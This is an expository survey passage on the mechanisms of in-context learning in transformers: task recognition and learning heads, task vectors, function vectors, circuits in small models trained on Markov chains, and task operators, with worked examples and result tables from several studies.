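Yang, Cho and Inoue (2025), in *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning*, looked for attention heads that do each of the two jobs in the narrower sense. Each label has a direction in the unembedding matrix, and together these directions span a small subspace, which is a plane if there are two labels. Let $a$ be a head's output at the query position, $P$ the projection onto this subspace, $u_{y^*}$ the direction of the right label and $u_{y'}$ that of a wrong one. The two scores are

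$$\text{recognition} = \lVert P a\rVert, \qquad \text{learning} = \frac{\mathrm{mean}_{y'\neq y^*}\; a\cdot(u_{y^*}-u_{y'})}{\lVert P a\rVert}$$

The recognition score is the amount a head writes into the label subspace, whichever label it promotes. The learning score is the share of that amount that separates the right label from the wrong ones. In this invented example, the direction for *positive* is (1, 0, 0), the direction for *negative* is (0, 1, 0), and the right answer is *positive*.

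| Head | Output | Recognition score | Push for *positive* over *negative* | Learning score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (3, 3, 1) | 4.24 | 0 | 0 |
| B | (3, 1, 0) | 3.16 | 2 | 0.63 |
| C | (1, −1, 4) | 1.41 | 2 | 1.41 |

Ranking the heads only by how much they raise *positive* would tie A and B for first place, although A raises *negative* as much as *positive*. The learning score avoids this mistake, but its division also removes any information about the size of the output. A head that wrote (0.01, −0.01, 4) would get the same score as C despite having almost no effect on the answer.

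Yang, Cho and Inoue applied the scores to six models with 3 to 34 billion parameters, on seven classification datasets with eight demonstrations per prompt. They took the top 3% of heads on each score, about 30 heads in Llama 3 8B. The recognition heads put more attention on the demonstrations' labels, while the learning heads put more on the query input. The recognition heads were also much the same across datasets, but the learning heads varied widely.

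The recognition heads are deeper in the model than the learning heads. In Llama 3 8B, which has 32 layers, their mean layer is 26.2, compared with 16.9 for the learning heads, and the order is the same in all six models. Yang, Cho and Inoue explain why learning comes before recognition by reading the intermediate states through the unembedding matrix. The right label overtakes the wrong ones after a few layers, but the labels as a group overtake unrelated words only much later.

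The recognition heads are unlikely to be the same as the FV heads, since most FV heads are in earlier layers. The recognition score measures how directly a head writes towards the output words, which probably favours late heads, whereas the FV score also counts indirect effects.

### Induction heads and the label set

Yang, Cho and Inoue found that induction heads overlap far more with recognition heads than with learning heads. On average, the top 10% of induction heads rank at roughly the top 20% for recognition but only the top 50% for learning. They conclude that induction heads mainly help the model recognise the set of possible labels, rather than select the right one.

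Their induction score sums a head's attention from the query position to the labels in a few-shot prompt, and is not computed on repeated random tokens. A head that attends to labels is well placed to write label words, so some of the overlap follows from how the score is defined. FV heads also attend to the labels, and some of them probably count as induction heads by this score.

The ablations are better evidence. Yang, Cho and Inoue measured both accuracy and the share of predictions that were permitted labels, right or wrong. Removing the top recognition heads in Llama 3 8B cut this share from nearly 100% to about 20%, and accuracy collapsed too. Removing the learning heads lowered accuracy by about 30% but the share by only about 10%, so the model usually still answered with a label but often chose the wrong one. Removing induction heads had much the same effect as removing recognition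 heads.

They also scrambled the letters of the demonstration texts, which leaves no mapping to learn. Removing the learning heads then had little effect, while removing the recognition heads still greatly reduced performance. When they replaced the labels with digits, removing the recognition heads found with the original labels had little effect. The digit result is hard to reconcile with their finding that, in Llama models, removing the recognition heads found on film reviews also ruins performance on datasets with labels such as *true* and *false*.

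The name "learning heads" may overstate what these heads do. When Yang, Cho and Inoue swapped the demonstration labels, so that good reviews had the label *negative*, removing the learning heads raised accuracy. They suggest that these heads capture the original mapping, which the swap makes invalid. If so, the heads mostly supply what the model could do before it saw the prompt, since heads that learned from the demonstrations would have followed the swapped labels.

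### Injecting the two kinds of output

To test what a vector can replace, Yang, Cho and Inoue used Todd and colleagues' procedure to build a vector from each group of heads, then added it at the middle layer of zero-shot prompts. Vectors from recognition heads raised accuracy to the few-shot level. Vectors from learning heads raised it much less, except in the two Qwen models, where both kinds worked equally well. Those models already scored above 20% without demonstrations, well above the others, so recognition had less to add.

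On these datasets, the vector therefore substitutes for recognition in the narrow sense, much as the trained vector for film reviews did. A learning head's output depends on the particular review, so averaging it over many prompts with different correct answers should cancel most of it.

The result reversed when the model had to write a short positive or negative film review. Another language model rated the reviews, and in most models vectors from learning heads gave better reviews than vectors from recognition heads. In Yi-34B, however, the reviews were worse with steering than without it. The prompt states which kind of review to write, so the model doesn't have to learn an unfamiliar mapping from the demonstrations, and the better reviews don't show that a vector can carry such a mapping.

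### Two circuits for sequences from many sources

Researchers can rarely say which tasks occurred in a language model's training. Training small models from scratch removes this uncertainty. In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) trained two-layer transformers on sequences from Markov chains, which are random processes where the probabilities for the next state depend only on the present state. Each chain had ten states and was defined by a table of transition probabilities. The researchers drew $K$ tables at random before training and kept them fixed. Each training sequence came from one of these chains, and the model had to predict the next state without any label identifying the chain. The chain corresponds to the task, and the earlier states correspond to the demonstrations.

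A model can predict well in two ways. It can count which states have followed the current one so far, which works for any chain, or it can identify the chain and use a table stored in its weights. Gibson and colleagues traced a circuit for each method by cutting connections one at a time and measuring how the predictions changed.

The *matching circuit* is an induction head that counts transitions. Its second attention layer averages the states that followed each earlier occurrence of the current state. In the sequence *A B A C A B A*, *A* has been followed by *B* twice and by *C* once, so the circuit gives *B* a probability of 2/3.

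The *pooling circuit* identifies the chain, and Gibson and colleagues call it a task recognition head, although it includes MLPs as well as attention. The first layer turns each pair of neighbouring states into a vector $\lambda(s_{i-1}, s_i)$. The second attention layer averages these vectors over the whole sequence, and the last MLP combines the average with the present state $s_n$ to produce a prediction:

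$$\varphi_n = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\lambda(s_{i-1}, s_i), \qquad \hat\pi_n = \psi(s_n, \varphi_n)$$

The average $\varphi_n$ is the task vector. The function $\lambda$ has to be nonlinear, because a linear one would give a sum of one term for each state in the pair, and the average would then reflect only how often each state occurs. That average would be nearly the same for *ABABABAB* and *AABBAABB*, since both contain four of each letter. Because $\lambda$ must be nonlinear, the MLPs are essential for building the vector as well as for using it.

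The patching test resembles injecting a task vector into a language model. Gibson and colleagues recorded the second attention layer's output on a sequence from one chain and inserted it into a run on a sequence from another. The model then made its prediction by applying the first chain's table to the current state of the second sequence. The patch replaces the step that reads the earlier states, but the last MLP still looks up the answer.

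In the matching circuit, the same patch would transfer an answer and not the task. The second layer outputs only what tends to follow the current state, so patching that output into a sequence with a different current state would carry over the original sequence's prediction. By construction, no single vector in this circuit represents the whole chain.

### Which circuit forms during training

The circuit a model ends up with depends on the number of chains it was trained on. All the models began by predicting from the overall frequency of each state. With fewer than about 94 chains, they then began to identify the chain, first from the frequencies of single states and then gradually from pairs of states. With more chains, they abruptly acquired the matching circuit and could predict sequences from chains that were not in their training data.

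Models trained on between about 94 and several thousand chains generalised for a time, then switched to identifying the training chains, which gives a lower training loss. Gibson and colleagues estimate from a fitted curve that the switch stops happening at about 7,000 chains, and a second extrapolation gives about 5,000.

The proposed explanation for the lower threshold is a race between circuits, in which the circuit that predicts better early on receives most of the later training signal. Slowing the growth of the matching circuit roughly doubled the threshold. Giving the model the identity of the chain, which speeds up memorisation, raised it about tenfold. The upper threshold seems to depend on capacity. In a simplified pooling model, removing one hidden layer from the last MLP reduced the number of chains the model could handle by a factor of ten.

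Pooling can also support learning in the broad sense. The simplified model predicted new chains almost optimally without an induction head when training covered enough chains and the task vector had at least about 100 dimensions, one for each entry in a ten-by-ten table. With few training chains, it identified stored ones even when the vector had room for the whole table. Similarly, linear decoders recovered the probabilities of the known chains from the full transformer's task vectors better than they recovered the transition statistics. A task vector can therefore either identify a stored task or encode the rule itself, depending partly on the variety of the training data.

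### A mixture of known tasks and a separate place for new ones

Yan, Yang and Zhong (2026), in *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers*, asked whether one model can use both modes. They trained small transformers on rolls of biased dice, on linear regression and on Markov chains. For each training task $k$, they defined the task vector $\theta_k$ as the model's average state on long sequences from that task minus its average state over all tasks. On shorter sequences, the state is approximately

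$$h_t \approx \mu_t + \sum_k \beta_{t,k}\,\theta_k + \nu_{s_t}$$

where $\mu_t$ is the overall average, $\nu_{s_t}$ encodes the current token, and the weights $\beta_{t,k}$ are positive and sum to one. The weights closely follow the probability of each task given the evidence so far.

Suppose there are two dice, equally common in training. Die A shows a six half the time, and die B one time in six. After one six, the probability that the die is A is 3/4, and after two it is 9/10, so the state should contain about $0.9\,\theta_A + 0.1\,\theta_B$. When Yan and colleagues replaced weights like these with random ones, the predictions moved towards the mixture of tasks given by the new weights, so the weights influence the predictions.

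Mixtures of this kind can't represent every new task, because three task vectors span only a plane, while a six-sided die has five free probabilities. Yan and colleagues trained more models on data in which three major tasks accounted for 90% and a varying number of minor tasks made up the rest. With enough minor tasks, the models also handled tasks from outside the training set, and their states on those tasks lay almost at right angles to the major tasks' vectors.

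They then removed each part of the state in the middle layers. The table shows what percentage of the benefit of context the model lost. A value above 100 means the loss rose by more than the whole benefit.

| Training data | Task vectors removed: major tasks | Task vectors removed: new tasks | Other subspace removed: major tasks | Other subspace removed: new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dice | 211.1 | 12.1 | 4.0 | 95.8 |
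| Markov chains | 132.0 | 13.1 | 2.1 | 99.6 |
| Linear regression | 83.6 | −1.0 | 3.0 | 85.4 |

Yan and colleagues found the second subspace by optimising on data from the minor tasks, so its importance for unfamiliar tasks is partly a result of their method. The method does not explain the subspace's small effect on the major tasks, and removing random directions did almost nothing.

A vector averaged over familiar tasks would therefore miss what the model uses for new ones. Patching in a whole state copied from a prompt could still work on a new task, because that state would include both subspaces. The framework also assumes that a compact summary of the context exists. In sequences with hidden strings of balanced brackets, the model tracked the entire bracket history, and the conditions for a task vector did not hold.

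The two studies differ on why diversity favours learning. Yan and colleagues attribute the change to the amount of data per task, because the change disappeared when they kept that amount fixed and was only delayed in wider models. Their results fit Gibson and colleagues' lower threshold, which depends on how fast each circuit forms, better than the upper one, which depends on capacity.

### When a task vector forms at all

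A model can perform a task from examples without encoding the task in one place. Yang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, trained small transformers on tasks such as linear regression, where each prompt has its own weights $w$ and every output is $w^\top x$. They copied the hidden state at the last demonstration's output into a placeholder at the start of another prompt, which otherwise contained only a new input.

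In a three-layer model, the mean squared error was about 0.25 with the copied state, compared with about 1.2 for random guessing, and somewhat lower with the demonstrations themselves. The weights vary continuously, so a prompt's exact task is almost certainly new to the model. The copied state must therefore carry some information about $w$ itself, so here a vector substitutes, though imperfectly, for learning from the examples.

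The result depended on several details of the set-up:

- *Prompt format.* The vector formed only when each output directly followed its input. With a separator between them, as in Hendel and colleagues' prompts, Yang, Lin and colleagues found no sign of one. They suggest that a pretrained model uses the meaning of an arrow to gather the task there, whereas in their models the separator is an empty placeholder.
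- *Depth.* Models with three to five layers gave the clearest vectors. In deeper ones, the task information spread over several layers, and in a model with eight layers the copied state worked hardly better than guessing.
- *Number of demonstrations.* The vector was clearest just before the error stopped falling, in some models after about four demonstrations, and became less distinct after that.

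They then added a second term to the training loss: the model's error on an input without demonstrations when it receives the state from a chosen layer. With this term, the vector worked almost as well as the demonstrations in the eight-layer model, provided the chosen layer was in the middle or later. Few-shot performance stayed about the same, but it improved on some unfamiliar prompts, and the models did much better when the rule changed partway through the prompt. The ordinary eight-layer model had learned the same tasks without such a vector, so good few-shot performance doesn't prove that a usable vector exists.

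### From small models to language models

The small models have two or three layers in some experiments and up to 16 in others, and each trains on a single kind of data. A language model trains on text that contains familiar tasks, new tasks and mixtures of the two, so the thresholds of 94 and 7,000 chains have no direct counterpart there. Gibson and colleagues suggest that large models divide the work similarly, with early layers gathering evidence, middle layers pooling it and later layers decoding it. They also write that no one had yet found a circuit in a large model that forms and retrieves task representations. The pairing and aggregation steps that Bakalova and colleagues traced in Gemma 2 look similar, but heads in Gemma 2 weight some demonstrations much more than others, while the pooling circuit weights them almost evenly.

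Yan and colleagues studied the geometry of recognising and learning tasks in 12 pretrained models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. They used 12 familiar tasks from Todd and colleagues, such as antonyms and English–French, and new variants that altered the input or the answer in an unnatural way. As the number of demonstrations grew, the models' states for each familiar task moved towards that task's vector. The states for the altered tasks stayed nearly at right angles to the familiar vectors in every model except Gemma 3 4B.

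This is weaker evidence than the same finding in small models. In their illustration from Qwen2.5 7B, three task vectors span a plane in a space of thousands of dimensions, and the vector for a fourth familiar task might well lie almost at right angles to that plane too. Yan and colleagues also acknowledge that they made no interventions in the pretrained models. Extracting a vector from the altered tasks and injecting it into a zero-shot prompt would directly test whether a language model's vector can carry a mapping that its weights don't already contain.

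## Tasks that a single vector does not carry

A rule that assigns 0 to short strings of letters and 1 to long ones exists only in the demonstrations, as the *Foo* and *Bar* labels do. On rules like this, patching a state in at the query position restores little of the model's accuracy. Injection also falls short when a task mixes two directions, when the answer is a long text, and sometimes when the task is to change a sentence's tone. In each case, the vector may lack information that the demonstrations supply, the model may need that information at other positions, or the effect of the demonstrations may depend on the query input.

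### Rules spread over several demonstrations

Zheng, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Distributed Rule Vectors is A Key Mechanism*, gave LLaMA-7B random strings with labels, as in *wkc → 0, hgqtrebm → 1, niaps →*. The correct label is 1 if the string has more than five characters and 0 otherwise. A single demonstration reveals little about this boundary, since *wkc → 0* shows only that strings of three characters count as short. Accuracy therefore rose slowly and passed 80% only with more than seven demonstrations, whereas one demonstration raised country–capital accuracy from 0 to 70%.

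They then tried two patches. The first copied the state at the final arrow from a run with real demonstrations, as Hendel and colleagues do. On the country–capital task, a state from a prompt with three or more demonstrations worked about as well as the demonstrations themselves. On the string task, accuracy stayed near chance (50%).

For the second patch, Zheng and colleagues built a prompt with different strings and random labels, then overwrote the state at every label with the state recorded at the corresponding label in a run with real demonstrations. They did not overwrite the state at the final arrow. This patch replaces the pairing and contextualisation steps. The heads at the query position still have to weight and collect what the labels contain, with the new query input available to them.

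The table gives accuracy in percent for several rules of this kind. Chance is 50%.

| Rule for label 1 | Real demonstrations | Final arrow patched, average over prompts | Final arrow patched, one prompt | All labels patched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than five characters (only *a* and *b*) | 78 | 61 | 57 | 66 |
| More than five characters (all letters) | 72 | 56 | 54 | 63 |
| Digit of 5 or more | 64 | 62 | 55 | 60 |
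| Second number at least as large as the first, 8 demonstrations | 57 | 51 | 50 | 53 |
| Same rule, 16 demonstrations | 71 | 56 | 55 | 61 |

Patching the labels did better than patching the arrow from a single prompt in every row, though the advantage was moderate. In the first row, the demonstrations add 28 points to chance, and the label patch recovers 16 of them. Zheng and colleagues write that the label patch did best on all these tasks, but on the digit rule the averaged arrow state did slightly better. They tested only LLaMA-7B, which they mention as a limitation.

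The problem here is mainly where the information is. It is present at the labels but doesn't reach the arrow in a form that another prompt can use. The reason is less clear. Removing the directions that encode string length from the states at the labels lowered accuracy in early layers but hardly changed it at layer 13, where the label patch works. The labels therefore seem to hold something more abstract than the length of the string before them. This counts against the possibility that the model compares the new string's length with the length of each example, in which case no state would contain the boundary.

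The model may instead collect the evidence and apply it to the query within the same few layers. Copying the state at the arrow would then transfer the answer for one string, as in the matching circuit for Markov chains. Either way, the result describes what LLaMA-7B does. In small transformers trained on linear regression, a single copied state can carry at least some of a new rule.

### One demonstration made from many

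If FV heads add up what they read from each demonstration, the sum might also lose information that the separate demonstrations contain. *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (Dong, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) proposes that an injected task vector works like a single demonstration, formed as a linear combination of the original ones. This Linear Combination Conjecture goes further than the weighted sum of per-demonstration vectors described earlier, because it also specifies how the model uses the sum.

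The theory comes from transformers with linear attention, which omits the softmax, trained on regression problems. Each demonstration is a pair of vectors $x_i$ and $y_i = Wx_i$, and the model has to predict $Wx$ for a new $x$. With all the demonstrations present, one attention layer can estimate the unknown matrix $W$ by adding up one product per pair. With a task vector, the model has only the combined pair, using weights $\beta_i$:

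$$\hat W_{\text{demos}} \propto \sum_i y_i x_i^\top, \qquad \hat W_{\text{vector}} \propto \Big(\sum_i \beta_i y_i\Big)\Big(\sum_i \beta_i x_i\Big)^{\!\top}$$

The second matrix is the product of one column and one row, so it has rank one and all its outputs lie along a single line.

A task that swaps the case of letters shows what this loses. Represent a letter by two numbers, the first for which letter it is and the second for its case, so that *a* is $(1,-1)$ and *A* is $(1,1)$. The demonstrations are *a → A* and *A → a*. Kept separate, they give

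$$\begin{pmatrix}1\\1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&-1\end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix}1\\-1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&1\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}2&0\\0&-2\end{pmatrix}$$

This matrix keeps the letter and flips the case. It maps *a* to $(2,2)$, which points in the direction of *A*. If we add the two demonstrations first, the combined input and the combined output are both $(2,0)$, and the resulting matrix maps *a* to $(4,0)$, which has the right letter but no case.

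Dong and colleagues prove a general version. Suppose a rank-one matrix $W$ maps $x$ to $y$ and $y$ back to $x$. All its outputs are multiples of one vector $u$, so $x$ and $y$ are too, and $W$ multiplies every such vector by the same number $c$. Then $y = cx$ and $x = cy$, so $c^2 = 1$ and $y$ is either $x$ or $-x$. They conclude that a task vector should fail on any task that mixes a mapping with its inverse, except when the mapping resembles copying or negation.

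They tested this in Llama-7B with ten demonstrations. Each pair of word types had one task for each direction and a third that mixed both directions, as in *go → going, eating → eat*. The table shows accuracy in percent.

| Task | One way: demonstrations | One way: vector | Reverse: demonstrations | Reverse: vector | Mixed: demonstrations | Mixed: vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower and upper case | 100 | 91 | 100 | 99 | 100 | 55 |
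| Present and *-ing* form | 99 | 95 | 100 | 97 | 80 | 41 |
| Singular and plural | 88 | 78 | 94 | 89 | 76 | 51 |
| English and Italian | 84 | 78 | 82 | 74 | 70 | 47 |
| Present and past tense | 98 | 91 | 99 | 96 | 52 | 33 |

The case task gives the clearest result. With the vector, the model usually gave the right letter but often in the wrong case, as in the example above. The two exceptions also behaved as predicted. With the vector, the model scored 98% on copying letters and 73% on antonyms, compared with 100% and 83% with demonstrations. The evidence is weaker for tenses, where the model scored only 52% on the mixed task even with demonstrations.

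But the proof covers a single pair $x$ and $y$, and a task contains many pairs. A matrix that copies every letter has to return 26 vectors in different directions, while the outputs of a rank-one matrix all lie on one line. The same is true of antonyms, and of turning lower case into upper case, where the vector scored 91%. Taken literally, the rank-one limit would rule out most of the tasks on which injection works. In a pretrained model the later layers already contain the mapping from *d* to *D*, so the vector doesn't have to supply it. The conjecture may still explain why combining both directions loses the information about which one applies.

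Another explanation for the 55% is that the copied state reflects the dummy query. If that query was a lower-case letter, the state may produce an upper-case answer, which would be right for about half of the test inputs. Sorting the results by the case of the dummy query would test this.

Comparing the vector with real demonstrations doesn't settle the matter either. In Llama-13B, adding the vector to a zero-shot prompt was about as accurate as giving one real demonstration on factual tasks (68.8% and 69.5%), but much more accurate on tasks such as verb forms (85.2% and 56.2%). The conjecture allows this, since a combination of ten demonstrations could be a better example than any one of them. That possibility makes the conjecture hard to refute by accuracy alone.

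If one combined demonstration carries too little information, several should help. Dong and colleagues replaced the states at all the arrows in a few-shot prompt, each with a vector from a different set of demonstrations. On the mixed tasks with four demonstrations, accuracy was 67.2% with no vector, 70.4% with one vector and 72.5% with a vector at every arrow. The gain over one vector is small, and on translation the two methods were about equal. On mixed tasks, a single vector probably lacks information about which inputs go with which outputs, but the experiments don't rule out a dependence on the query.

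### Demonstrations as a change to the weights

The sum of products $y_i x_i^\top$ is a matrix, which can treat different inputs differently. Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, show that the effect of a context can always be written in this form. Let $W$ be the first weight matrix of the MLP in some layer. Let $a$ be the attention output that feeds into it at the query position without the demonstrations, and $a_C$ the output with them. Then

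$$W a_C = \left(W + \frac{W(a_C - a)\,a^\top}{\lVert a\rVert^2}\right) a$$

Multiplying out the right-hand side confirms this, because $a^\top a$ cancels $\lVert a\rVert^2$ and leaves $Wa + W(a_C - a)$. The MLP therefore behaves as if the demonstrations had changed its weights by a rank-one matrix. This is the smallest change that has this effect, measured by the sum of its squared entries.

The change depends on the query input, because both $a$ and $a_C$ do. Suppose $W$ is the identity matrix. For one query, $a = (1,0)$ and $a_C = (1,2)$. For another, $a = (0,1)$ and $a_C = (1,1)$. The two changes are

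$$\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\2&0\end{pmatrix} \quad\text{and}\quad \begin{pmatrix}0&1\\0&0\end{pmatrix}$$

Applying the first change to the second query does nothing at all, since it sends $(0,1)$ to zero.

Whether a fixed vector can replace the demonstrations depends on how much $a_C - a$, the difference they add to the attention output, varies across queries. If it were the same for every query, adding it as a vector would reproduce their effect exactly. The matrix would still vary, because the formula divides the difference by a different $a$ each time, so a varying matrix doesn't by itself show that a fixed vector must fail. In the example, the difference is $(0,2)$ for the first query and $(1,0)$ for the second, so no single vector fits both.

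With linear attention, we can see where the variation comes from. If $k_j$ and $v_j$ are the keys and values at the demonstration tokens and $q$ is the attention query, then

$$a_C - a = \Big(\sum_j v_j k_j^\top\Big)\, q$$

The matrix in brackets depends only on the demonstrations and has the same structure as the sum of products in the case-swapping example. A fixed matrix could replace the demonstrations in such a layer, but a fixed vector could do so only if $q$ were always the same. In ordinary attention, the softmax makes the weights depend nonlinearly on the query, so even a fixed matrix is only an approximation.

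Dherin and colleagues tested such an approximation. They computed the exact changes for up to 100 calibration queries with the same context and fitted one matrix to all of them. With more calibration queries, the model with this matrix came closer to the model with the full context on 100 new queries. But the model was a single transformer layer trained on linear regression, so the experiment is weak evidence of how well one matrix would work in a language model.

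The identity is also limited as an explanation, because it holds for any prompt and any weights, including those of an untrained network, and the model never computes the changed matrix. With the skip connections of a real transformer, the equivalent change also includes a vector, which Dherin and colleagues compare to function vectors and task vectors. On this view, injecting a vector reproduces one part of the demonstrations' effect and leaves out the part that multiplies the input.

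### Constant vectors and maps that depend on the query

Kwon, Choi and Sohn (2026), in *Distributional Alignment as a Criterion for Designing Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, measured how much of the effect of demonstrations a constant vector fails to capture in pretrained models. They tried to predict the difference between the final-layer state at the query position with demonstrations, $h_{\text{icl}}$, and the state without them, $h_{\text{zs}}$. The constant version adds the average difference over 256 queries to $h_{\text{zs}}$. The linear version adds $Wh_{\text{zs}}$, with a matrix $W$ fitted to the same queries, so the added vector changes with the input. Neither version uses the queries' labels. A third version replaces the matrix with a small neural network.

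The table gives the average accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B on eight text-classification datasets, with 30 demonstrations per prompt. The function-vector and patched-state results come from the paper's own reproductions of the methods of Todd and colleagues and Hendel and colleagues, respectively.

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No demonstrations | 63.5% |
| Constant vector, final layer | 55.7% |
| Function vector, earlier layer | 66.8% |
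| Patched state, earlier layer | 70.8% |
| Linear map, final layer | 75.2% |
| Two-layer network, final layer | 77.7% |
| Demonstrations | 82.7% |

Injecting the constant vector did worse than injecting nothing, while the linear map recovered more than half of the improvement from demonstrations. The map also matched the few-shot predictions more closely. Kwon and colleagues compared each method's label probabilities with the few-shot ones using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two are identical. It was 0.694 for the constant vector and 0.147 for the map.

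The constant vector failed largely because it was added after the last layer. There it shifts the final state by the same amount for every input, like the fixed offset for antonyms, so it can't help tell a good review from a bad one. The trained vectors described earlier, injected at a middle layer, did slightly better than eight demonstrations on a mix of word and classification tasks. The comparison therefore shows that the effect of demonstrations on the final state depends on the query, but not that a constant must fail at every layer.

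Kwon and colleagues also counted only the probabilities of the permitted labels, so injection couldn't help by making the model answer with a label, which was its main benefit in the earlier classification experiments. Demonstrations can still help the model choose the right label for a particular text, but here the function vector added only about three points.

The linear map has much more capacity than a vector, with nearly 17 million numbers in Llama 3.1 8B compared with 4,096. Even so, applying it only at the first generated token did not help with long answers. On grade-school maths problems, the model solved 22.3% without demonstrations, 20.4% with the map and 49.7% with demonstrations. Fitting the map on all positions and applying it at every generated token raised accuracy to 28.6%. For long answers, position seems to matter as well as dependence on the query.

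### Task operators

In the layers where attention heads read the demonstrations, their effect has an exact form. Let $w$ be the share of a head's attention that goes to tokens outside the demonstrations. Let $u'$ be the output the head would have if it could attend only to those tokens, and $b$ what it takes from the demonstrations. As Xiong, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Capturing In-Context Learning Dynamics with Task Operators*, point out, the head's output $u$ is then

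$$u = w\,u' + b$$

The demonstrations thus contribute $b$ and also reduce everything else the head reads, because its attention weights must sum to one.

Suppose a head gives 60% of its attention to the demonstrations, with $u' = (2,0)$ and $b = (0,1.2)$. Its few-shot output is $0.4 \times (2,0) + (0,1.2) = (0.8,1.2)$. Adding only $b$ in a zero-shot run gives $(2,1.2)$, so the head's contribution from the rest of the prompt is 2.5 times as strong as in the few-shot run. Function vectors have this problem by design, because the FV heads keep running and the injection adds to their output.

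A task operator reapplies both parts. Xiong and colleagues ran prompts with eight demonstrations and 32 different queries, without using the right answers, and averaged $w$ and $b$ over the queries for every head in every layer. They computed a separate average for each fixed word of the prompt's template, one for the tokens of the query input, and one for the tokens the model generates. In a zero-shot run, they multiplied each head's output by its $w$ and added its $b$. The formula is exact for one prompt but approximate after averaging. Because $b$ is now a constant, the intervention depends on the query only through $u'$.

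The next table shows accuracy in percent for Llama 3.1 8B.

| Task | No demonstrations | Patched state | Function vector | Task operator | Demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | 1.6 | 53.1 | 64.1 | 71.9 | 71.1 |
| Word forms | 10.9 | 75.0 | 63.3 | 81.3 | 82.8 |
| Upper case | 0.0 | 88.3 | 50.8 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Reversing a sequence | 0.0 | 6.3 | 6.3 | 51.6 | 48.4 |
| Removing duplicates | 0.0 | 2.3 | 2.3 | 28.1 | 37.5 |
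| Grade-school maths | 37.9 | 41.3 | 41.7 | 75.8 | 80.1 |

The operator nearly matched the demonstrations on all but one of these tasks, while the two vector methods almost completely failed at reversing sequences and removing duplicates. On two harder question sets, where demonstrations helped this model by less than three points, the operator didn't help. The gap between the methods also varies by model. In Qwen3-8B, the function vector reached 57.0% on removing duplicates, against 65.6% for the operator and 76.6% for demonstrations, so a single vector sometimes carries much of such a task.

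Position explains much of the difference. In Qwen3-4B, Xiong and colleagues removed the operators from some kinds of token and measured accuracy again.

| Tokens with operators | Translation | Reversing | Removing duplicates | Grade-school maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Template only | 67.2 | 7.8 | 9.4 | 79.6 |
| Template and query input | 66.4 | 18.0 | 2.3 | 77.3 |
| Template and generated tokens | 67.2 | 8.6 | 10.9 | 85.4 |
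| All three | 67.2 | 39.1 | 17.2 | 86.2 |
| Demonstrations instead | 69.5 | 43.8 | 24.2 | 89.4 |

Translation needs only the template tokens, which include the query position. Reversing a sequence needs both the query input and the generated tokens, since neither alone comes close to the full result. A vector added only at the query position doesn't change the states at the query input. This limit also applies to the country–capital task.

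The role of the scaling is less certain. Using only the template tokens, Xiong and colleagues refitted the operator with either the scaling or the added part alone. Each version scored 0% on all the word and sequence tasks, and they conclude that both parts are necessary. But function vectors and patched states, which involve no scaling, reached 94.5% and 92.2% on the upper-case task in the same model. The added part was tested in every head in every layer at once, so its failure doesn't imply that an added vector fails at one well-chosen layer. The scaling seems necessary to reproduce all the heads together. It is unclear how much of the operator's advantage comes from scaling and how much from covering more heads and positions.

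### Changes of tone and style

Brumley, Kwon and colleagues (2024) had found earlier that no single kind of vector worked for every task. In *Comparing Bottom-Up and Top-Down Steering Approaches on In-Context Learning Tasks*, they compared function vectors with in-context vectors, a method from Liu and colleagues. The in-context vector method uses the difference in a model's activations between contrasting examples, such as a toxic sentence and its polite version, and adds a vector at every layer without searching for important heads.

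The experiments used the 7-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2. Four tasks called for a precise answer: antonyms, synonyms, capitalisation and country–capital. In the other two, which concerned behaviour, the model had to rewrite a toxic sentence politely or continue a negative sentence positively.

On the four precise tasks, function vectors did better than in-context vectors in every setting, including ordinary sentences. On the two behavioural tasks, in-context vectors did better, and the function vector for positive continuations moved the model away from the desired tone. However, how well in-context vectors changed the tone depended heavily on which demonstrations they came from, and at high strengths they made the text repetitive.

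The comparison wasn't quite equal, because Brumley and colleagues tried several strengths and numbers of demonstrations for the in-context vectors but used each function vector at its fixed strength and standard layer. Moving the function vector to the middle layer improved its average result on the behavioural tasks by about 10%, and adding it at two middle layers improved it by up to 21%. Its weaker results on those tasks were therefore partly due to the choice of layer. Neither change helped on the precise tasks.

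The remaining failures probably occur because the vector lacks information about the task. For each task, Brumley and colleagues added up the causal effects of the 20 highest-scoring heads, and this total correlated strongly with how well the function vector worked. It was high for country–capital and low for rewriting toxic sentences. They suggest that no small set of heads controls such behaviour. The test may also miss the relevant heads, because it measures the probability of the first token of one right answer. A polite version of a sentence can begin in many ways, often with the same word as the original, so a head that affects the tone of the whole sentence could score close to zero.
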